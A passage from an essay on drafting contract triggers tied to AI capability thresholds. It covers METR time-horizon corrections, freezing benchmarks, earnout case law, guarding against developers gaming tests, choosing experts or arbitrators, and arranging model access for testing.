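The correction of 3 March 2026 fixed a mistake in METR's curve-fitting software, which had penalized steep curves and so made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the time horizon came out too long. According to METR, removing the penalty cut recent models' values by up to 20%. The cut for Claude Opus 4.5 may have been smaller, but any cut above 6.25% would bring its value of 320 minutes below the 300-minute line.

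Later corrections could change the answer again. METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. The version that best predicted results on unseen tasks used the same steepness for every model, unlike METR's headline method. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, also found that the shared steepness worked better, then improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Their work may well produce a better estimate, but the parties need to know which estimate their contract means, and it can be the one they agreed on even if it is scientifically out of date. METR also gave a range of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so the parties separately need to decide how the contract should treat uncertainty.

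A trigger that compares the model with an older one still depends on which tasks are used. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon about 54 times as long as that of the first GPT-4. On the new tasks the ratio was 91, partly because GPT-4's time horizon fell by 35%. The difficulty of reaching a given ratio also depends on the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI models, so a payment due at "ten times the present time horizon" would be much easier to earn by going from 3 minutes to 30 than by going from 30 minutes to five hours.

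The success rate matters as well, because a clause that gives only a task length is ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% time horizon, inferred from METR's figures, was only about 70 minutes.

METR's tasks could not settle whether a model meets the licence's original test, which requires an 80% success rate on jobs that take an engineer a week. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable. The length of a job is also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, so a job listed at 40 hours could plausibly take 10 hours or 160. The parties would do better to list the jobs in the licence than to describe them as week-long and argue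 later about which ones qualify.

### Freezing the measure and naming a successor

To freeze a measure, the parties name its version and give a neutral custodian a complete copy, including the tasks, the scoring code, the harness and the formula that turns results into a score. The custodian should also hold the checkpoint of each model that may need to be re-measured later. When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

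The contract also needs to oblige someone to run the test. METR has no duty to the parties and warns that it may skip some releases. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos to its time-horizon chart in May 2026, the chart had no value for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and Nguyen and Fithian describe the chart as ending with that Mythos version. A trigger that depends on "METR's published time horizon" could therefore remain undecided indefinitely. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, so a hired tester would need a realistic deadline.

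Freezing a test also preserves its errors. Parties who had frozen the first version of FrontierMath, which Epoch still makes available, would have been stuck with errors in 42% of the problems. To avoid this, the contract can allow corrections but not redesigns. A correction repairs a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, as METR's March fix did, while a redesign changes what the test measures. METR's January update would count as a redesign, because METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Under this rule, a licence signed on the original tasks would have included the March fix but not the new tasks, unless both parties agreed to adopt them.

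Some corrections will arrive after a determination. If the expert had ended the licence in February based on the figure of 320 minutes, the licensee would have wanted its rights back in March, when the developer might already have promised the new model to someone else. Allowing corrections indefinitely would leave every determination open to the next statistical improvement, but allowing none would let obvious errors stand. A sensible compromise is a short period, perhaps 60 days, during which a correction can reverse the result for the future only. The licensee would regain access to new models, but the developer would owe nothing for the weeks in between. A large one-off payment needs different treatment, such as having a third party hold the money until the period ends.

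When a test becomes too easy or is no longer available, the parties need a replacement and a way to convert the old threshold. They can work out the conversion by running both tests on the same older models. METR's figures show how this works for a threshold of 200 minutes on the original tasks. GPT-5 scored 138 minutes on those tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289. On the new tasks they scored 214 and 320. Any new threshold between those two scores still puts GPT-5 below it and Claude Opus 4.5 above it, so the parties could disagree by more than 100 minutes unless the contract specifies a formula. One option is the geometric mean. The old threshold of 200 is about the geometric mean of 138 and 289, and the geometric mean of 214 and 320 gives a new threshold of about 262 minutes.

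Wiggin suggests that the parties hold regular reviews to update performance thresholds. These reviews are useful while both sides still want the contract to work. Once a determination is near, one side usually gains from refusing to agree, so the contract needs a default that applies without agreement.

A recent American case about surgical robots shows what can go wrong when a contract leaves out a successor. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health in 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. J&J promised up to $2.35 billion more, called an *earnout*, if the company's robots reached certain milestones. Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) reports that the robots reached none of them after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed the regulatory route for some of the devices.

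The agreement to sell Auris to J&J named one route through FDA review, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The FDA closed that route for the first surgical use of one robot and required a more demanding review. Auris's former shareholders argued that the implied covenant of good faith, a duty that Delaware law adds to every contract, required J&J to pursue the new route. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) because the agreement had repeatedly named the old route, and the parties could have foreseen a change and provided for it. The ruling removed the basis for about $300 million of the damages, according to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues.

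*Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026), a post on a blog for deal lawyers, advises drafters to consider that the regulator might eliminate, replace or modify the approval that the contract names. This advice applies even more strongly to AI benchmarks, which change so often that any change is foreseeable. If the benchmark in the software licence disappeared and the contract named no successor, a court that followed the Delaware reasoning might refuse to supply one. The developer could then be unable to end the licence even if every newer test put its model far above the old threshold.

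### When one party can influence the result

A developer that wants to reach a capability threshold can prepare its model for the test. According to *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from early in the debate over METR's chart, only 14 of the tasks were between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models stood in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could improve its model's time horizon by training on similar material, sometimes without meaning to.

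A suspicious result may have an innocent explanation. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks that accounted for most of the difference. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If a contract had set the trigger at ten hours, including the public tasks would have determined whether the model crossed it, even if everyone had behaved honestly. Keeping the tasks secret from both parties protects against deliberate training and means the expert doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. Before choosing a test, the parties should also check who has seen it. Epoch AI discloses, for example, that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has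 exclusive access to part of it.

In the hosting contract, the developer wants to stay below the threshold. It could keep its strongest model for internal use, submit a weaker checkpoint, or stop training just short of a compute limit. It might also influence what an outside tester publishes. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report, though this does not show that OpenAI changed any result. Because a developer may be able to block a public report, the trigger should depend on the score the tester calculates and sends to both parties, not on whether a report is published.

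The problem is clearest in earnouts, because the buyer controls the business after the sale but pays more if it succeeds. Suppose a large software company buys a small AI laboratory and promises the former owners $500 million if the laboratory's model passes the 80% test within three years. The buyer now decides how many chips the laboratory gets. It can avoid the payment by moving the laboratory's best researchers to another project, and it may have a legitimate business reason for doing so.

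J&J lost the part of its appeal that dealt with this kind of conduct. The sale agreement required it to use commercially reasonable efforts, measured by its usual practice for comparable priority devices. According to the summary published with the Delaware Supreme Court's decision, that wording barred J&J from giving the milestones lower priority whenever profits or competition favored other work. The court also upheld a finding of fraud over a false statement by J&J's chief executive. The trial court had awarded more than $1 billion, and the final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the former shareholders.

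The two halves of the case suggest that courts will enforce a specific promise much more readily than they will supply a missing one. The owners of the AI laboratory should therefore ask for a comparison they can check, such as the same computing budget per researcher as the buyer's own model team. If the contract promised only "reasonable efforts", they would have to prove what a reasonable AI company does, in an industry with few settled practices.

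Contract law offers some protection even without such a promise. Under a general rule often called the prevention doctrine, a party may not rely on the failure of a condition if its own wrongful conduct caused the failure. Under Delaware's implied covenant, a court may similarly require a party to use its discretion reasonably if it has exploited that discretion to defeat the main purpose of the contract. But the former owners would still have to show that the buyer acted wrongfully. They would also have to show that the model would otherwise have passed, which is hard to prove if nobody finished training it.

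A contract can make proof easier by stating the consequences of interference. For example, if a developer withholds a model from the test, the expert can treat the trigger as met. The penalty needs an exception for real safety concerns, so that a developer who pauses training after finding a security problem doesn't lose money for it. Extending the earnout deadline by the length of the pause would protect the former owners without pushing the buyer to resume too early.

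### A specimen trigger

The following wording adapts these ideas to the software licence. It leaves out who makes the determination and how the parties can challenge it. The wording is untested, so it is only a starting point for negotiation.

> **(1)** The Trigger occurs when a Covered Model succeeds in at least 80% of all attempts on the Test. **(2)** A Covered Model is any checkpoint the Developer has trained, whether or not released. **(3)** The Test is Version 1 of the 200 software jobs, scoring code and harness that the Custodian holds, with five attempts at each job. **(4)** The Custodian may correct errors but may not change what the Test measures. A pending determination waits up to 45 days for a correction, and the expert then excludes any job still in doubt. **(5)** If fewer than 150 jobs remain usable, Version 2 replaces Version 1. The Custodian converts the threshold by the formula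 in Schedule A, using the reference models it holds. **(6)** A determination stands despite later corrections. However, a correction within 60 days may reverse it for the future. **(7)** Neither party may train a model on the jobs, withhold a Covered Model from the Test, or delay work on one to affect the result. If a party does so, the expert decides the Trigger against that party. A documented safety pause is not a breach.

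| Phrase | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "at least 80% of all attempts" | Counts all 1,000 attempts equally, so the developer cannot report only the best of five |
| "whether or not it has released it" | Covers a model that the developer keeps for internal use |
| "Version 1 of the 200 software jobs" | Replaces the vague description "jobs that take a skilled engineer one week" |
| "scoring code and harness" | Prevents either party from changing the score by changing the software around the model |
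| "may not change what the Test measures" | Lets in a repaired answer key but keeps out new tasks |
| "waits up to 45 days" | Covers a gap like the 32 days between Epoch's warning and its corrected benchmark, without allowing endless delay |
| "fewer than 150 jobs" | Sets a clear point at which the successor takes over |
| "using the reference models it holds" | Makes the conversion possible after developers withdraw older models |
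| "for the future" | Restores the licensee's access without reopening past payments |
| "in order to affect the result" | Separates evasion from ordinary business decisions, though someone must still prove the motive |
| "against that party" | Treats the trigger as unmet if the developer trained on the jobs to end the licence, and as met if the licensee interfered to keep it |
| "documented safety pause" | Protects real caution but requires records from the time of the pause |

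## Choosing who decides: expert, arbitrator, court or committee

The specimen trigger gives the expert two very different tasks. The first is to count how many of 1,000 attempts at the software jobs succeeded. The second is to judge why a developer delayed work on a model, because under the last clause the expert decides against a developer who did so to affect the result. A person who is good at running test software has no special skill in judging motives. The parties therefore need to work out which questions the determination involves before they choose who makes it.

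### The four routes compared

The parties can send a dispute to an expert, an arbitrator, a court or a committee. A committee has no legal status of its own. The contract may have the committee's members act as experts or arbitrators, or let one party's directors decide.

| | Expert | Arbitrator | Court | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI testing | High, if the parties choose well | As high as the parties want | Usually low, so witnesses explain | Depends on the members |
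| Duty to hear both sides | Only if the contract creates one | Yes | Yes | Depends on its rules |
| Power to order disclosure | Only what the contract grants | Yes, against the parties | Yes, and often against outsiders | Usually only what the contract grants |
| Confidentiality | Usually private | Usually private | Usually public | Depends on its rules |
| Enforcement abroad | By a claim for breach of contract | Under the New York Convention | Under treaties and local law | Usually by a claim for breach of contract |

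Expert determination is quick because it is informal. No statute or code of procedure governs it, as Saidov explains in *Challenging a Third-Party Expert Determination* (2019). If the contract sets no procedure, the expert chooses one, and most experts hold no hearing. A licensee could therefore lose access to new models without seeing the developer's evidence, unless the contract gives it a right to respond.

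Disclosure matters a great deal in AI disputes because the developer holds the checkpoints, training logs and internal test results. Arbitrators in England can order a party to produce documents, and a federal statute in the United States lets arbitrators summon witnesses and require them to bring records. An expert has to rely on the contract for any such power. But a court case can make the contract itself public, as Musk's did with the 2019 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI.

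Arbitration has a clear advantage for payments across borders. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitral awards and can refuse on only a few grounds. Suppose the buyer of the small AI laboratory owes the former owners $500 million and keeps its assets in Singapore. The owners can ask a Singapore court to enforce an arbitral award, but if they have only an expert's decision, they must first sue for breach of contract and win. The parties can get some of the benefits of both by having an expert decide the score and an arbitrator turn the result into an award.

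Enforcement matters less to a party that can act alone. A developer can stop sending new models, and a cloud provider can switch off a service. But their counterparties may need a court, and Saidov notes that courts can back an expert's decision with an injunction or an order to perform the contract.

Saidov also points out that an organisation can serve as an expert but not as an arbitrator. A testing group such as METR could therefore make the determination in its own name. It would want protection from liability first, because the losing party can sue an expert for negligence, whereas English statute protects arbitrators unless they act in bad faith. A small non-profit is unlikely to take on a dispute worth billions of dollars if a negligence claim could bankrupt it.

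Arbitration can be quick, despite its reputation for being slow. In *Expert Determination in Commercial Contracts*, Jones blames that reputation partly on the temptation to copy court procedure. He describes disputes about the quality of work in which the arbitrator inspects the work and rules within days. An arbitrator with the right background could do much the same by watching the 200 software jobs run.

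### Four questions in one dispute

The dispute over the software licence can contain four questions:

- What did the model score?
- Was the test valid?
- What do the contract's words mean?
- Did either party act in bad faith?

A Delaware ruling of August 2026 on the sale of a video-monitoring business shows how a court might divide questions like these. The seller was due an extra payment (an earnout) of up to $6 million if the business's recurring revenue over 12 months exceeded $2.6 million. The buyer reported $2,436,639 and paid no earnout. The seller thought the buyer had left out at least $215,000, enough to put revenue over the threshold. It also alleged that the buyer had sidelined the founder, who managed 80% of the customer relationships, and had pushed revenue into the month after the deadline. The contract sent disputes about the earnout to an independent accountant.

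In *Georgia Security Solutions, LLC v. NewCBN, LLC*, Laster (2026) let the accountant decide only the accounting questions of how much revenue there was and whether the buyer had wrongly excluded or deferred any of it. The court kept the questions of which months counted, whether the buyer had withheld documents and whether it had broken its promises about running the business.

Under the same approach, an AI expert would decide what the model scored. The expert would also be the natural choice to judge whether the test was valid, for example whether the harness crashed or the jobs leaked into the training data.

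Deciding who should interpret the contract's words is harder. Laster let the accountant interpret only terms closely tied to the calculation. An AI expert could probably decide whether an engineer who restarts a crashed run has given the model "human help". But whether "the Developer" includes a sister company that trained the model is a legal question, and a technical expert has no advantage in answering it.

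Proving bad faith usually requires internal emails and the questioning of witnesses, so the issue suits a court or an arbitrator. The parties can still give it to an expert if they do so explicitly. In *Fortis Advisors v. Stillfront* (February 2026), which Laster discusses, the contract entitled the seller to the maximum earnout if the buyer had reduced it in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court let the accountant decide whether the buyer had done so because the answer affected the amount due. The specimen trigger is similar because interference by one party changes the result. But the seller in *Stillfront* had insisted to the lower court that the accountant was an arbitrator, and Laster considers it an open question whether the outcome would have been the same without that concession. The specimen would be safer if an arbitrator decided whether a party had interfered and the expert then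 applied the answer.

Dividing the questions among decision-makers takes time. In the video-monitoring case, the buyer sent its revenue figure in February 2024. The ruling came 29 months later and settled only who would answer which question and which claims could go ahead, so the accountant still had to calculate the revenue. An AI model would be obsolete long before a dispute over it reached that stage.

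### How a court tells an expert from an arbitrator

Under the contract in the video-monitoring case, the accountant's decision was "deemed to be an arbitration award". Laster gave the phrase some weight but still found that the parties had agreed on an expert rather than an arbitrator. They had chosen an accountant, named no arbitration body or rules, provided for no hearing and limited the answer to the range between their own two figures.

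Whether the decision-maker is classified as an expert or an arbitrator affects how much they can decide. Delaware courts presume that parties who choose arbitration want the arbitrator to resolve the whole dispute, including its legal issues, and that parties who choose an expert want an answer only within the expert's field, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Guidance on ADR Provisions to Resolve Earnout Disputes*.

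Delaware courts distinguish arbitrators from experts mainly by how much authority the decision-maker has. Someone who can decide every factual and legal issue, after both sides have presented their case under procedural rules, is probably an arbitrator. Someone who decides a factual issue that calls for special knowledge, through a less formal process, is probably an expert. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Terrell v. Kiromic* (2023) from a report by a committee of New York lawyers.

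Two earlier Delaware cases show how an expert's powers may be limited. In *Chicago Bridge v. Westinghouse* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court held that an expert appointed to calculate a price adjustment after the sale of a company could not consider legal issues, which lay outside the expert's field, as JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports. In *Penton v. Informa* (2018), the parties disagreed about using evidence from outside the contract. Clifford Chance (2018), a law firm, reports that the Court of Chancery decided this question itself because the parties had agreed on an expert, and then found that the contract excluded such evidence. An expert in a Delaware dispute over an AI threshold should therefore not assume they may use the negotiators' emails to decide what the threshold means.

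In England, the name a contract gives the decision-maker carries some weight, but the rest of the contract can override it. Jones lists signs that point towards arbitration, including duties to give reasons and to consider rival arguments. In *Wilky*, the court gave the word "expert" its ordinary meaning because nothing else in the contract displaced it. Mondaq, another legal publisher, concludes that a clause should state both what the procedure is and what it is not, which explains the common formula "as an expert and not as an arbitrator".

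Section 7601 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR) lets a party ask a court to enforce an agreement that a chosen person will decide a valuation or another issue. The court may enforce it as if it were an agreement to arbitrate. A licensee could use the statute against a developer who refused to take part in the process. But the statute only helps get the process started, and the parties still have to define what the chosen person decides.

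The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) warns that courts outside Delaware vary in how they treat the word "arbitration". It advises parties to state whether the decision-maker is an expert or an arbitrator, who decides the limits of that role, which terms the decision-maker may interpret and what remedies are available. Remedies matter in a threshold clause because an expert who finds that a model has crossed the threshold may have no power to order the developer to act.

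### Who decides the limits of the expert's mandate

An expert's mandate is the set of questions that the contract allows the expert to answer. A leading English case on the limits of that mandate involved Barclays, which had put £250 million into two hedge funds and joined the partnership that managed them. After Barclays withdrew its money, the partnership claimed that the bank's profits should go into the partners' shared pool. The partnership agreement sent disputes about profit allocations to an accountant, who could also decide any dispute about "his jurisdiction". However, the managing partner had not yet allocated any profits.

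Thomas (2011), in *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP*, held that the accountant could act only after an allocation, so there was nothing yet to decide. He also held that a court ultimately decides the extent of an expert's jurisdiction, even if the contract gives the expert "final and binding" power to decide it.

The software licence has a similar condition, under which the expert acts only when the developer gives notice. This works because the developer is the party that wants the finding. If the hosting contract used the same wording, the developer could prevent a determination by never giving notice, even if the cloud provider had alarming test results. The hosting contract should therefore let either party start the process.

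The parties also can't count on a court to read the expert's mandate broadly. English judges read arbitration clauses broadly because they assume that business people want one tribunal for the whole dispute. Thomas refused to assume this for expert clauses, since these normally leave other disputes to the courts. A threshold clause should therefore list each question the expert is to decide. If it instead refers to "any dispute about the model's capability", the parties could end up arguing about whether that includes a fault in the harness.

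Even within the mandate, the expert's interpretation of the contract's wording isn't always final. Thomas drew on an earlier judgment by Lord Justice Hoffmann, who distinguished ambiguous words from imprecise ones. An ambiguous term has a correct meaning, and an expert who applies the wrong one has gone outside the mandate. When a term is imprecise, the expert decides whether the facts fit it.

"At least 80% of all attempts" has a definite meaning, so an expert who counted only the best attempt at each job would be answering a different question. The hosting contract's "serious help" to an untrained person is imprecise, so a court would probably leave its meaning to the expert. The word "most" in the 2019 definition of AGI could be ambiguous, in which case a judge can choose the right reading, or merely imprecise, in which case the decision-maker can.

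In the same case, Lord Neuberger, who sat with Thomas, suggested that an expert who has to decide a disputed point of law could also state what the result would have been on the other view. This could save a great deal of time. Suppose the model scores 84% if engineers may restart a crashed run and 81% if they may not. The model passes the 80% threshold on both readings, so nobody needs a judge to interpret "without human help". If the lower figure were 78%, a judge could decide which reading is correct, and the expert would not have to repeat the test.

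### When the contract may already have ended

If a threshold clause ends the licence that contains it, the losing party might argue that the expert's authority ended too. An English court considered this kind of argument in 2024, in a case about a building site in Kent.

Dandara, a housebuilder, agreed to buy land with planning permission for 123 homes if the seller completed certain earthworks by 2 December 2023. On 3 December, Dandara served notice to terminate the contract, and it later sued for its deposit. The seller disputed the termination and asked the court to pause the claim because the contract sent "any dispute or difference" to an expert. In *Dandara South East Ltd v Medway Preservation Ltd*, Brightwell (2024) paused the claim. He noted that there seemed to be no earlier decision on whether an expert clause could survive separately from its contract. He held that this one could,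 at least where the parties disagreed about whether a later event had ended the contract, because they had evidently wanted one procedure for all their disputes.

The ruling helps a party that wants the expert to proceed, but it is a first-instance decision about an unusually wide clause. A court might treat an expert clause limited to the model's score differently. The parties can avoid the problem by stating in one sentence that the procedure continues after the licence ends.

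Wide wording has limits too. In another English case, the court declined to read "any dispute arising between the parties" literally, according to Maitland Chambers' *Persimmon Homes Ltd v Woodford Land Ltd* (2011). One party wanted rectification, which means correcting a written contract to match what the parties agreed, and only a court can grant it. For example, if the parties had agreed on an 80% threshold but typed 60%, the expert could not correct the figure.

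Dandara also argued that questions about soft ground and methane were too complicated for an expert to decide in 30 working days. Brightwell was unconvinced, partly because parties to construction contracts regularly let experts settle factual disputes quickly. He contrasted *Cott v Barber* (1997), in which the British Soft Drinks Association had appointed an expert with no experience of resolving disputes. Neither the contract nor the association had rules for the process, and the court refused to hold the parties to expert determination. An AI trade body that agreed to appoint experts without adopting a procedure could cause the same problem.

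### Appointing the panel

The parties can name a pool of candidates when they sign, or they can let an outside body appoint someone when a dispute arises. A pool is easier to agree on at signature because neither side yet knows exactly what the dispute will be about. But the list goes out of date quickly in AI, where an independent researcher may be working for the developer a year later. An outside body can choose from whoever is available, provided it knows the field. In the Dandara contract, the president of the surveyors' institution or of the Law Society would appoint the expert if the parties could not agree within ten working days. AI evaluation has no professional body with a comparable record of appointing experts. The parties could sensibly combine the two approaches by renewing a pool every year and having an established arbitration institution draw names from it and replace anyone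 who drops out.

The contract also needs to match the decision-makers' expertise to the questions they will decide. Saidov mentions a 2017 Australian case, *Raskin v Mediterranean Olives*, in which the expert clause was too uncertain to enforce. The clause gave no procedural directions and didn't explain how to handle a dispute that crossed several fields of expertise. The dispute about intrusions into hospital networks involves at least two fields, eliciting a model's abilities and defending a hospital's network, and few people are skilled in both.

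Conflicts of interest are probably the hardest problem. Evaluators rely on developers for paid work, computing credits and early access to models. An evaluator who rules against a developer may reasonably worry about losing access to the next model. Researchers with no connection to the developer may be connected to a competitor or to a cloud provider that owns part of the developer. If the parties excluded everyone with a past connection to any of these companies, they might have nobody left who could run the test.

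A more practical approach is to ban the most serious conflicts and require disclosure of the rest. The ban could cover shares, current pay and job negotiations involving either party or its largest investors. Candidates could disclose other work from the past three years, and each side could have five working days to object. The developer should also promise not to withdraw a panel member's access to its models because of the decision. That promise would be hard to enforce, since the developer could give another reason for withdrawing access, but breaking it would carry some legal risk. None of this is established practice in AI contracts.

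A party can also delay the process by not paying the expert. The Dandara contract split the expert's fees equally unless the expert directed otherwise, and it prevented this delay by letting either party pay the other's share and recover it as a debt. Refusing to sign the expert's terms of engagement can also stall the process. *Avoiding expert disputes* (Freedman and Harris, 2012) discusses *Cream Holdings v Davenport*, an English appeal about a party's position when the expert proposes reasonable terms that fit the contract. The parties can avoid a dispute over terms by attaching a standard engagement letter to the contract.

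Freedman and Harris also warn about communications between an expert and only one side. This matters for AI because an evaluator will often need the developer's engineers to get a model running. The contract could allow these conversations if the evaluator records them and sends the licensee a copy the same day. Otherwise, an innocent exchange about a software setting might look like private advice on how to interpret the results.

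One expert is usually enough to count successes on an agreed test. For a risk threshold, three people could cover the separate skills, for example an AI evaluator, a network security specialist and a lawyer to run the procedure. An odd number avoids most ties, but a panel can still produce a puzzling result if the contract doesn't specify what its members vote on:

| Panel member | Did the model reach 80%? | Was the test valid? | Has the model crossed the threshold? |
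|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the developer must show both that the model reached 80% and that the test was valid. Two of the panel's three members accept the first point and two accept the second, but only one accepts both. The developer wins if the panel votes on each question separately, but loses to the licensee if it votes only on the overall result. Voting on each question is better when the panel has to give reasons, because the reasons then support the result. The contract could also leave the technical questions to the technical members, since the lawyer on the panel may have little to add on whether the model reached 80%.

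If the members disagree about a number, they can use the median, or middle value, which gives a single biased or careless member less influence than an average would. For example, if the members put the score at 76%, 79% and 95%, the average is about 83%, which is above the threshold, but the median is 79%, which is below it.

A supermajority rule favours the party that benefits if nothing changes. If four of five members must agree that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer in the software licence needs four votes, while the licensee needs only two to block that finding. The parties might want that protection for an irreversible payment, but they should negotiate it openly. A contract that requires unanimity or allows abstentions also needs a rule for deadlock. The chair could cast the deciding vote, or the parties could start again with a new panel. A new panel would take longer,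 so the party that benefits from delay may prefer it.

The timetable needs to allow time for testing. The Dandara contract gave the expert 30 working days. The parties could use 15 of them for their first submissions and another ten to answer each other, which might leave the expert only five days to decide. METR's evaluations take longer than five days, so an AI panel on this timetable would have to start testing on the day it was appointed, while the parties were still writing their submissions.

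The following clauses continue the specimen trigger and, like it, are untested:

> **(8)** Either party may start a determination by written notice. The Appointing Body then draws three members from the pool in Schedule B within five working days. **(9)** The members act as experts and not as arbitrators. They decide only the model's score, the validity of the Test and the meaning of the technical terms in Schedule C. **(10)** They decide each question by majority and take the median of their figures for any number. They give short written reasons and state the score under each reading of a disputed term. **(11)** No member may hold shares in, receive pay from or negotiate a job with a party or an investor listed in Schedule D. **(12)** An arbitrator decides every other dispute, including whether a party interfered with the Test, and the members apply the arbitrator's decision. **(13)** This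 procedure continues after the licence ends.

Clause 12 avoids a contest between a court and an expert, but it doesn't make the arbitrator faster. The members should report the score without waiting for a ruling on interference.

### The Determinations Committees in finance

Financial firms have used standing committees for a similar problem since 2009. A credit default swap is a contract that pays its buyer if a borrower, such as a company or a government, defaults. Thousands of swaps may depend on whether the same event counts as a default. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees decide that question for every swap on the industry's standard terms, so the parties don't have to argue over each contract separately.

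Under the rules for most of the committees' history, a full committee had 15 voting members, ten from dealers and five from investment firms. Deciding whether a default event had occurred required 80% of the votes, or 12 of 15, so the ten dealers needed the support of at least two investment firms, and any four members could block a decision. If the committee fell short of 80%, the question went to three outside reviewers. The larger the committee's majority, the harder it was for the reviewers to overturn the majority's position. The industry has been reconsidering the committees' governance since a review in 2024, so anyone who copies this design should check the latest rules first.

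Critics mainly object that committee members trade the same contracts they rule on. A bank that has sold protection against a Greek default loses money if the committee finds that Greece has defaulted. On 1 March 2012, the European committee ruled that the restructuring of Greece's debt had not yet triggered credit default swaps. Eight days later, after Greece had forced reluctant bondholders into the deal, it ruled that the swaps should pay out. The first ruling drew accusations of self-interest, but both votes were unanimous, and Greece's use of force on the bondholders is enough to explain why the second ruling differed.

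The committees' membership would be a poor fit for AI disputes. A bank may have sold protection on one borrower and bought it on another, so it has some reason to want a consistent rule. A developer's interests are much less varied, because it will usually be the licensor in a licence and the customer in a hosting contract. A committee of developers and their customers would probably split along the same lines repeatedly. The committees' system of outside review is more useful for AI contracts. Two parties could let their own technical staff try to agree on the score, and send the question to three independent reviewers only if the staff cannot agree.

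### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has power over model releases, but it sits inside the organisation whose models it judges. It belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the for-profit company. OpenAI agreed on the committee's role with the state of California when it restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and to send that contract to the attorney general.

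Several terms separate the committee from the company's commercial interests. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but may not sit on the company's. On safety and security issues, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.

This gives the committee more power than a panel that only decides whether a model has crossed a line. But a halt is poor evidence that a model has crossed OpenAI's thresholds, because the committee can act below them. A cloud provider could avoid this problem with a contract clause that lets it suspend any model whose release the committee has halted. The provider would still depend on the committee to act. It would have no say in who sits on the committee and no right under the memorandum to present evidence, because the memorandum applies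 only to OpenAI and the attorney general.

*Terrell v. Kiromic* suggests how a Delaware court might treat a contract that lets one party's committee decide, much as the 2019 AGI clause relied on OpenAI's board. Jason Terrell, a former director of a biotechnology company, disagreed with the company about his stock options. Their agreement let a committee of the company's board interpret its terms, and the committee sided with the company. A lower court dismissed Terrell's claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed because the lower court had not meaningfully reviewed the committee's interpretation. A licensee that accepts the developer's safety committee as the decision-maker may therefore be able to get a judge to review how the committee read the contract. The case would help the licensee much less in a dispute over how the committee tested the model.

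## Test evidence: access, elicitation and party-run tests

Only the developer can give a panel access to the model in dispute, and the licensee may have no evidence beyond the logs of its two-week trial. So the parties need to agree when they sign what the developer must hand over, who runs the tests, and how hard the testers must try to elicit a capability before the model's failure to show it counts as proof that the model lacks it. No such procedure from an AI contract has become public. The closest practice is that of organisations that test models for developers, usually under confidentiality agreements.

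### From the checkpoint to the logs

A developer may save hundreds of checkpoints while it trains one model, so the parties first have to identify the one in dispute. When training ends, the developer can give the custodian a *hash* of the final file and of any earlier checkpoint it has tested. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the file. The custodian can hold older models for comparison, but a developer will probably refuse to let the weights of its newest model leave its data centre. The hash lets the custodian check later that the developer has kept the same file.

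Testers usually reach the model through an API, as METR (2026) did when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so they can't see which model is answering them. A file's hash doesn't prove that the server is running that file. Someone from the custodian should therefore watch the developer load the file, check its hash and start the server.

Next, the parties agree on which version of the model to test. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Tests under the software licence need a version that won't refuse an ordinary programming job because a filter wrongly flags it as hacking. Tests under the hosting contract, which sets a risk threshold, need to cover both versions because an intruder may find a way around the filters. The parties also have to list the model's tools and decide whether it can use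 the internet, where it might find the test answers.

The panel should write the test protocol before anyone sees a result, because afterwards each side can see which rules would make it win. The protocol covers the number of attempts, the time allowed for each, and when an engineer may restart a run. Suppose the model succeeds in 794 of 1,000 attempts and 20 of the others crash. The score is 79.4% if crashes count as failures and 81% if the panel leaves them out. If the contract's threshold is between those scores, whether the licence ends depends on a rule that nobody thought about in advance.

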